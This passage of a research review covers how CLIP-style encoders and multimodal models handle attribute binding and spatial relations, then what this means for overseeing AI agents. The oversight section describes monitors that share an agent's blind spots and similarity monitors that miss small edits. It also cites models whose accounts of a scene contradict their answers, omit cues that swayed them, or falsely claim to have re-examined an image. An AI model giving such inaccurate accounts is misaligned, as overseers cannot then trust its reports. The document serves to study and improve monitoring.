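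Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, also avoid swapped captions, but deliberately target the text encoder. They train the model to restore hidden attribute and relation words using the picture, and hidden parts of the picture using the caption. Neither restoration loss changes the image encoder, but their matching losses do.

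Compared with a control trained on the same COCO data, their CLIP model gained 26.9 points on ARO's word-order tests and 2.3 on attributes. It scored 43.2% on What's Up, where guessing gives 41.7%. NegCLIP shows much the same pattern, so large gains on word order don't depend on training with swapped captions and seem to come from a better text encoder.

### What SigLIP 2 adds

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) tests whether more varied training helps at full scale. During training, a decoder attached to the patch vectors writes the caption, predicts the coordinates of the box around whatever a phrase describes, and writes the phrase for a given box. An automatic detector supplies the boxes, using phrases from the web captions.

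In the last fifth of training, two image-only losses train the encoder to match a slowly updated copy of itself that receives more of the picture.

These tasks don't require the single image vector that SigLIP 2 compares with captions to keep each colour paired with its object, because the decoder uses the patch vectors. This is true even of describing the contents of a box, which seems like good practice for binding because the colour and the object have to come from the same place.

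The effect on binding is small when the pictures are controlled. SigLIP 2 outscores SigLIP encoders of the same size on CompoSET by 1.1 points with the B/16 encoder and 0.4 with the 400-million-parameter one. On exchanged colours, the gains are 1.9 and 0.3 points. The B/16 encoder has a larger gain, 9.9 points, on swapped words in SugarCrepe++. That benchmark never changes the picture, and SigLIP 2 also gains 7.3 points on the text-only version, so much of the improvement may come from a better text encoder.

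The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new losses, because SigLIP 2 also has a different tokenizer, which splits text into units, and its B/16 encoder had a further round of training on selected examples. If the added tasks mainly improve the patch vectors, their benefit should be clearer in a language model that receives those vectors than in matching images to captions.

### Changing only the scoring

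The remaining methods don't change the image encoder, so any gain must come from the text or from how it is compared with the image. In *BindCLIP*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze a large CLIP model and trained a scorer with about 520,000 parameters to choose between two captions for an image. The scorer compares every word in both captions with patch vectors from two layers of the image encoder. It then divides a fixed amount of weight among the possible matches, so a patch matched strongly to one word has less weight left for the others. Words without a visible counterpart can go unmatched.

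BindCLIP trains the scorer on about 143,000 pairs from COCO, covering replaced objects and attributes, swapped roles, negation and positions. It therefore still uses hard negatives, but only to train the scorer.

| Accuracy (%) | CLIP | BindCLIP | Gain, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations and attributes | 57.7 | 60.3 | 2.6 (2.2 to 3.0) |
| SugarCrepe | 78.4 | 79.2 | 0.9 (0.0 to 1.7) |
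| What's Up, single images | 27.7 | 29.1 | 1.5 (−1.7 to 4.8) |
| What's Up, both images in a pair | 1.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 (1.2 to 5.1) |

Of the three main scores, only ARO shows a gain clearly above zero. (The lower limit for SugarCrepe is just below zero before rounding.) The last row is a stricter version of What's Up, in which a model can't succeed by always preferring the same preposition. BindCLIP gets 17 of 410 pairs right, up from 4, so it uses the picture, but rarely well enough to get a pair right.

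Exchanging the two captions exactly reverses BindCLIP's score. Song and colleagues argue that the model's preference must therefore come from the image, but a scorer that subtracted one caption's plausibility from the other's would show the same reversal without using the image.

An ablation provides better evidence. It removes the matches between particular words and patches but keeps the total weight of each word and patch. This lowered accuracy on the study's own spatial tests by 4.7 to 14.3 points, but on ARO, accuracy fell by 1.0 point for relations and rose by 0.9 for attributes. Matching words to regions therefore seems to help with where things are, but not with which object has which attribute.

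The encoders don't change, so CLIP's ordinary zero-shot classification is unaffected, but search is slower. A search engine can store one vector per image in advance and compare it with any query, while BindCLIP has to process the patches again for every pair of captions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *ABE-CLIP* that they improved attribute binding on several benchmarks without any training. For a caption about a green car and a blue scooter, their method shifts the vector for "car" towards "green" and away from "blue". It compares each word with the image patches most similar to it and combines the result with CLIP's usual score. Because both encoders are frozen, the gains would have to come from information already in CLIP's vectors or from the captions alone.

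### Telling the explanations apart

The linear map, BindCLIP and ABE-CLIP can't change the image encoder. NegCLIP, C2LIP, DreamLIP and SigLIP 2 all train it, but only DreamLIP has a result on controlled pictures that suggests a substantial change in how its vectors represent pairings, and only for colour. For NegCLIP and C2LIP, the available evidence suggests that the improvement is mostly on the text side.

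Swapping encoders between NegCLIP and CLIP would show whether NegCLIP's gain on ARO comes from its text encoder or its image encoder. NegCLIP started from a released CLIP model and trained only briefly, so the two models' vectors should still be compatible. Researchers could pair NegCLIP's text encoder with CLIP's image encoder, and the reverse. If the first pairing keeps most of the gain, the text encoder accounts for most of it. The same swap would work for C2LIP and its control.

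DreamLIP trained its encoders from scratch, so they can't be exchanged with another model's in this way. Linear probes could instead compare DreamLIP's image vectors with those of an ordinary CLIP trained on the same images. The scenes should contain many objects, because scenes with two are too easy to show a difference. They should also include combinations of colour and shape that the probes weren't trained on, to show whether detailed captions teach a general rule.

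Scoring CompoSET's exchanges by total similarity, as *Test-Time Matching* proposes, would also help. If hard negatives only teach the text encoder to recognise odd captions, NegCLIP should do no better than CLIP on this measure. If DreamLIP has learned to bind colours, it should be right much more than half the time.

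## What multimodal agents inherit and what it means for overseeing them

An AI agent that works from screenshots or camera images passes them to a multimodal language model, which answers questions about them or decides what to do next. The agent rarely chooses between two captions by cosine similarity, so CLIP's trouble with swapped colours matters only if it carries through to the language model's output. Some of it may, but where researchers have traced errors through the whole model, most of the information loss occurred in the language model rather than the encoder.

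### What the language model receives

Most multimodal language models use the encoder's patch vectors, not its single image vector. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. Qwen's developers started from released SigLIP 2 encoders and trained them further on images of varying size. A small network merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one vector for the language model. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel screenshot would yield 4,096 patch vectors, which the network would merge into 1,024.

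Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from intermediate encoder layers to the activations of the language model's first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in all five Qwen3-VL models, answers about photographs depended on the vectors from the encoder's final layer, and the intermediate ones had almost no effect.

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) explains why another open model uses an encoder trained with language. It compares PE-lang, which was already adapted to language models, with a DINOv3 encoder of the same size, and concludes that alignment with language is still necessary for efficient training. The two encoders learned from different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, but it fits the earlier evidence that captions reduce the amount of training needed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published comparable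 descriptions of the encoders in their closed models, so outsiders can only infer from behaviour what those models inherit.

Some models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma 4 12B, for example, feeds pixel patches almost directly into the language model. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measures what such a model has to learn for itself. It compares how well two small language models, one trained on raw patches and the other with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder in front, predict the text that goes with an image. With each image's patches shuffled, the two did almost equally well on five of six kinds of image. With intact images, the encoder helped, most of all with reading. On digits that the model had to read off a document, access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder and by only 2 to 3 points without it.

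SigLIP 2 never trained on shuffled images, which may exaggerate how much of its benefit disappears. Still, a caption-trained encoder's patch vectors clearly carry a lot of information about how an image is arranged, even though its single image vector does badly when only the arrangement differs. Larger models can learn most of this without a pretrained encoder. By the same measure, Gemma 4 12B and two other encoder-free families came close to recent models that have one.

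### One encoder, with and without a language model

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with multimodal models that use CLIP's frozen encoder. Each multimodal model's score is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether a picture shows what a caption describes. The tests below use pairs of pictures with a caption for each, and a pair counts as correct only if both matches are right.

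| Pairs correct (%), guessing 25 | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5, same encoder |
|---|---|---|
| What's Up, left or right | 1.9 | 93.2 |
| What's Up, on or under | 23.3 | 52.4 |
| What's Up, in front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 |
| MMVP | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Winoground | 27.8 | 39.8 |

CLIP's failure on left and right therefore can't come from information missing in the encoder's output, and it doesn't come mainly from CLIP's training data either. When Li and colleagues trained CLIP further on LLaVA's data with the encoder frozen, it still got only 1.9% of the left-right pairs correct, and adding hard negatives lowered this to 1.0%.

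The patch vectors made a large difference. LLaVA's score on left and right fell to 8.7% when it was retrained so that its language model received only the encoder's summary vector. A version trained the same way on all 576 patch vectors scored 68.9%. But patch vectors alone weren't enough. A CLIP-style model given patch vectors and information about their positions reached only 22.3%, and a stronger text encoder lowered its score. The language model's processing of the patches seems to matter too.

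Telling left from right is a favourable case for LLaVA because the patch vectors arrive in order. The model only has to find the mug and the plate and compare their places in the sequence. On Winoground, where the pictures more often differ in which thing has which property or role, the same language model gained only 12 points over CLIP. A dual encoder's failures therefore don't always carry over, but some kinds may.

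### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), by Tong and colleagues, makes the best-known case for inheritance. They searched two image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. For the MMVP test, they wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Most multimodal models of the time scored below chance at getting both questions about a pair right. GPT-4V and Gemini did better but stayed far behind people.

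Tong and colleagues also sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as counting, orientation and viewpoint. Across these kinds, the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP encoders, had a correlation of more than 0.7 with CLIP's own scores. They concluded that CLIP's weaknesses pass to the models built on it. That may be partly right, but nine points make for a loose correlation, and some kinds of question could simply be hard for any system. The pairs also differ in DINOv2's single image vectors and not in CLIP's, while the language model receives patch vectors. (Nobody in the study looked for the opposite pairs, which CLIP separates and DINOv2 confuses.)

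The attempted remedy shows more clearly that the encoder limited this model. Replacing three quarters of CLIP's features in the original LLaVA with DINOv2's raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 81.8 to 75.8. Giving the language model both encoders' vectors, interleaved by position, raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without lowering the instruction-following score.

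With LLaVA-1.5, however, interleaving raised the score only from 24.7% to 28.0%, or from 37 pairs to 42. The step from LLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 had already raised it from 6.0% to 24.7%, with the same CLIP encoder at the same resolution. Better training of the rest of the system therefore raised the score more than adding a second encoder did, even though the answers supposedly couldn't be recovered from the CLIP vectors.

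### Models that do worse than their own encoders

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that models often do much worse than their encoders allow, which suggests that the encoders' blind spots are not the main limit. They tested four frozen encoders, each paired with the language model Vicuna, on tasks that require looking rather than knowledge. In one task, the model has to choose which of four marked points in the second picture corresponds to a point marked in the first. To test the encoder alone, the researchers chose the point whose patch vector was most similar to the one at the marked point in the first picture. They used similarly simple methods to test the encoder on the other tasks, except that judging depth required a small trained network.

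| Accuracy (%) | CLIP alone | CLIP + Vicuna | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 + Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two pictures of a scene (guessing 25) | 53.2 | 18.1 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Same part of two similar objects (25) | 38.4 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Parts with the same use (25) | 29.5 | 17.1 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Which object is closer (50) | 85.2 | 62.3 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Which picture has the same art style (50) | 76.1 | 53.8 | 67.5 | 53.0 |

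With either encoder, the language model scored at most 10 points higher than with a blank picture, and sometimes it scored lower. DINOv2 was the best encoder on most tasks when tested alone, but never produced the best multimodal model. A ranking of multimodal models can therefore be a poor guide to what their encoders represent.

Fu and colleagues then separately trained the encoder, the connector and the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. They also found that the patch vectors still supported good answers deep inside the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a test of outlining objects, where visual information built up over the first two thirds of the language model and then dropped steeply.

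The gap between encoder and model is partly an artefact of the comparison. Comparing the patch vectors at the marked points relies on knowing where those points are, while the language model has to find them. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) tested newer models with probes that were not given the locations. In one task, two pictures contained the same four squiggles in different places, and Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the copy of a marked squiggle. Comparing the vectors at the known locations was right every time, because the copies were identical in every pixel. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer was right 64% of the time, and the model itself 41%. The model's failure to use information it has therefore accounts for about 20 points of the roughly 60-point gap.

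Zhang found a different fault when the model had to match photographs of different objects of the same kind, for example by finding the same part of two different animals. A probe at the answer position did no better than the model, but comparing the patch vectors inside the language model did 16 points better, so the information was present in the patches but never reached the answer. The model compared the pictures using a few dozen attention heads, the parts of the network that let one picture's patches draw on the other's. Training only these heads, 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points.

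Researchers still disagree about why models lose visual detail. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models are best at matching things they can map to a name. Zhang's nameable shapes raised the model's accuracy, but they raised the probe's by about as much, so the model still left about as much information unused. Directing the model to the right part of the image can help whatever the cause. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) improved accuracy in four families of models without training, by masking the image to highlight regions that the models' deeper layers already attended to.

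### Where spatial answers go wrong

The clearest test of inheritance uses images with no familiar objects. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) pairs a cloud of blue points with a red copy that has been shifted, resized or rotated. One question is which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones. A model can't answer from what it has learned about how mugs or plates usually stand.

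Linear probes on CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 all recovered the direction with an average accuracy of 83% to 85%, so captions made no visible difference. Some of that accuracy may not depend on training, since Kutluozen and colleagues could recover positions even from an untrained network. Probes were right 97% to 100% of the time about shifts and changes of size, but only 57% to 78% of the time about rotations.

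Four open multimodal models built on such encoders scored between 47% and 52%, about chance, although open models of this kind score 85% to 94% on What's Up and similar tests. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about rotation. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on the simplest task rose from 47% to 89% when it was given the points' coordinates as text, so it could do the reasoning.

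The information also survived most of the way through the language model. Probes at the position where the model produces its answer distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy, even in the last layer. The models gave high probability to both "left" and "right" and chose between them nearly at random.

Gazak and colleagues call this a routing bottleneck and tried to locate it by training different parts of the models on 1,000 examples. Training the last few layers of the language model recovered between −3% and 17% of the possible gain. Training the layers before them recovered 96% to 102%, and three of the four models then reached between 82% and 86%. The fault therefore seems to lie in how the earlier layers prepare the information rather than in the final choice of a word. This is still a broad location, since the earlier layers in LLaVA-OneVision are the first 23 of 28.

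Training improved the models' answers but hardly changed what probes could recover from their encoders, so the improvement didn't require better encoders. It was also narrow. Qwen models trained on rectangular grids did no better on circular ones, and Qwen2.5-VL was still at chance on rotation after training on 1,000 examples of it. The encoder may be part of the problem with rotation, since the encoder probes were also weakest there.

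### Stronger models

The larger closed models did much better. On Sophon, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%, while untrained people scored 84% to 94% on seven of eight tasks and 71% on the other. Rotation was still hard, and Opus 4.6 got it right only 54% of the time.

Delisle and Perona tested three closed models on 200 items from CompoSET, whose paired pictures differ by a single edit. Each item required four choices, two between captions and two between pictures, and they repeated every choice with the options reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 42.5% of the items entirely right, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%.

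These scores aren't directly comparable with the best dual encoder's 13.9%, because guessing passes 16.7% of items when four similarities decide the result but only 1 in 16, or about 6%, when a model makes four separate choices. The two smaller models therefore probably did a little better than guessing. With 200 items, the margin of error puts Sonnet 4.6 between about 36% and 49%, well ahead of both smaller models.

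Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose the right picture far more often when it came first (76.5%) than when it came second (30.0%). This preference for the first picture has nothing to do with the encoder, and it is another way a model can have the relevant information and still answer wrongly.

Neither study tested the stronger models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released, so the scores are best taken as a lower limit on what current agents can do. They show that a system of this kind can tell apart many scenes that dual encoders confuse, but not whether a better encoder or a better language model was responsible.

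### Consequences for oversight

None of these studies paired an agent with a second system that monitors it, so what they imply for oversight is inference. The most obvious worry is that a monitor built on the same kind of encoder as the agent will miss the same things. Suppose that the agent misreads a share p of some kind of scene, that the monitor does too, and that their errors have a correlation ρ. Both then misread a scene with probability

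$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If an agent and its monitor each misread 10% of scenes, they both misread the same scene 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together. A monitor that tends to make the same errors as the agent can therefore look accurate when tested alone and still catch few of the agent's mistakes.

Giving a monitor a different encoder from the agent's may not make their failures much less correlated. Fu and colleagues attached four different encoders to the same language model, and the results were about equally poor. The open models in Sophon had different encoders and different language models and still failed on the same questions. They shared the general recipe of joining a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model with a limited amount of further training. Whoever builds a monitor should therefore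 measure how often it fails together with the agent, rather than assume their failures are independent because the two have different parts.

An alternative that takes little compute is a monitor that compares the scene with an approved description and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is too low. This can catch a completely wrong scene, but it can't confirm that a scene is correct. In CompoSET, CLIP's vectors for a picture and its edited version have an average cosine similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes. A threshold loose enough to tolerate ordinary changes in lighting or camera angle would probably accept most such edits too. The monitor might also miss differences that the agent it checks can detect.

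CLIP can classify a photograph by a word written on it instead of by the object it shows. Ge and colleagues also found that a caption-trained encoder contributes most to reading. An agent needs to read its screen, so giving weight to text is often right. But text can misdescribe what is around it, and this could mislead both the agent and a monitor that receives the same image. It is unclear how far the effect in CLIP carries over to current agents. Repeating a decision with the text covered would at least show whether the decision depended on it.

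Overseers can't assume that an agent's description of what it saw is accurate, or that its answer agrees with that description. In Sophon, open models often described the pictures wrongly in fluent and correct terminology, and in 25% to 30% of cases they gave a correct description but an answer that contradicted it. Opus 4.6 described the pictures correctly 84% of the time, but its answers contradicted its descriptions in a third of cases. When it had to describe and answer in one reply, the two contradicted each other for 56% of the rotations but only 4% of the shifts. Further training improved the open models' answers while their descriptions stayed wrong, so a correct action doesn't show that the agent's description is reliable.

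*A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites others' findings that multimodal models are less likely to mention a cue that influenced them when it is in an image than when it is in text. Some models also describe images that aren't there, or claim to have looked at an image again when they haven't. An overseer should therefore check an agent's account of a scene like any other output, and not treat it as a report of what the encoder represents.

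### Possible checks

Minimal-edit tests are the most practical check because they need no access to the model's internals. The tester changes one thing in an image and checks whether the agent's answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies this to visual illusions and finds that many models keep the same answer when the picture no longer supports it. It argues that a reliable model should also keep its answer when an edit makes no relevant difference. A test needs both kinds of edit, since otherwise a model could pass by changing its answer every time. Scoring the original and edited images as a pair also exposes a fixed answer like Qwen's "counterclockwise".

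Making good edits takes work because someone has to check each one for unintended changes. The number of tests also limits what a perfect score can establish. If an agent passes 300 independent tests without a mistake, its true failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). This bound doesn't cover kinds of edit the tester left out, and scores on CompoSET vary widely from one kind of edit to another.

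Probes can detect information that an agent's answer leaves out, but they don't show what the agent acts on. Zhang tested this in two models by removing the part of each model's activity that the probe used to predict the answer, or making it two or four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the models' answers didn't depend on what the probe had found, even though the probe's predictions about the picture were correct.

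A probe also has to fit the encoder that the agent uses, since further training inside a multimodal model can change what a probe recovers, as Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva found with grey pictures. Qwen's developers retrained SigLIP 2, so a probe fitted to the published version may give misleading results for Qwen3-VL. For both reasons, probes seem more useful for monitoring the scene than for monitoring the agent. If the overseer knows in advance which property matters, such as whether a valve is to the left of a mark, a probe trained on that property could report it without going through the language model.

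An image-only encoder such as DINOv2 could provide a second check. When Fu and colleagues compared patch vectors directly, DINOv2 matched points between two pictures of a scene far better than CLIP (81.9% against 53.2%), so it may be good at detecting that something has moved since an approved reference picture was taken. It would work best outside the language model, because most of its advantage disappeared inside the model. But DINOv2 has no text encoder for checking descriptions, and it can barely read text in images. It also would not fix weak binding, since it did no better than CLIP on most tests of which attribute belongs to which object.

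The last possibility is to build a model whose visual features people can read and alter. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, started from sparse autoencoders that others had trained on a language model's text and whose features already had labels. They froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the connector between them, with the loss

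$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\big\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers and captions. In the second, $e^l$ is the visual vectors in layer l of the language model, and M is the set of layers used. This term is small if the autoencoder can rebuild the visual vectors from features it learned on text. A patch that shows a dog should then activate the feature already labelled "dog". Adding the second term made the most active features match the picture's content about three times as often.

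These features have an advantage over ordinary probes because altering them changes what the model says. The researchers remove an object by subtracting its feature's direction from the patches where it appears, and replace it by adding another feature's direction. This worked 35% better for removal and 47% better for replacement than editing the vision encoder's own features. An overseer could use the same operation to test whether an agent's decision depends on a particular object, which neither a probe nor the agent's own explanation can establish.

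The encoder strongly affected where features appeared. With a small Gemma model, the patch that most activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% of the time for CLIP. If the boxes cover about a fifth of the picture on average, CLIP did no better than picking patches at random. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's loss, which applies to the whole image and does little to make each patch represent only its own contents. CLIP did better with larger language models but stayed well behind DINOv2.

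Caption training therefore makes this kind of oversight harder, although the agent itself may cope with misplaced information. The method also requires training the connector for this purpose, which slightly lowered the smallest model's performance. An overseer can't tell from a list of active features, such as "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", which colour goes with which shape unless the features appear in the right places. With a CLIP encoder, the overseer could face the same ambiguity as a dual encoder choosing between two captions.
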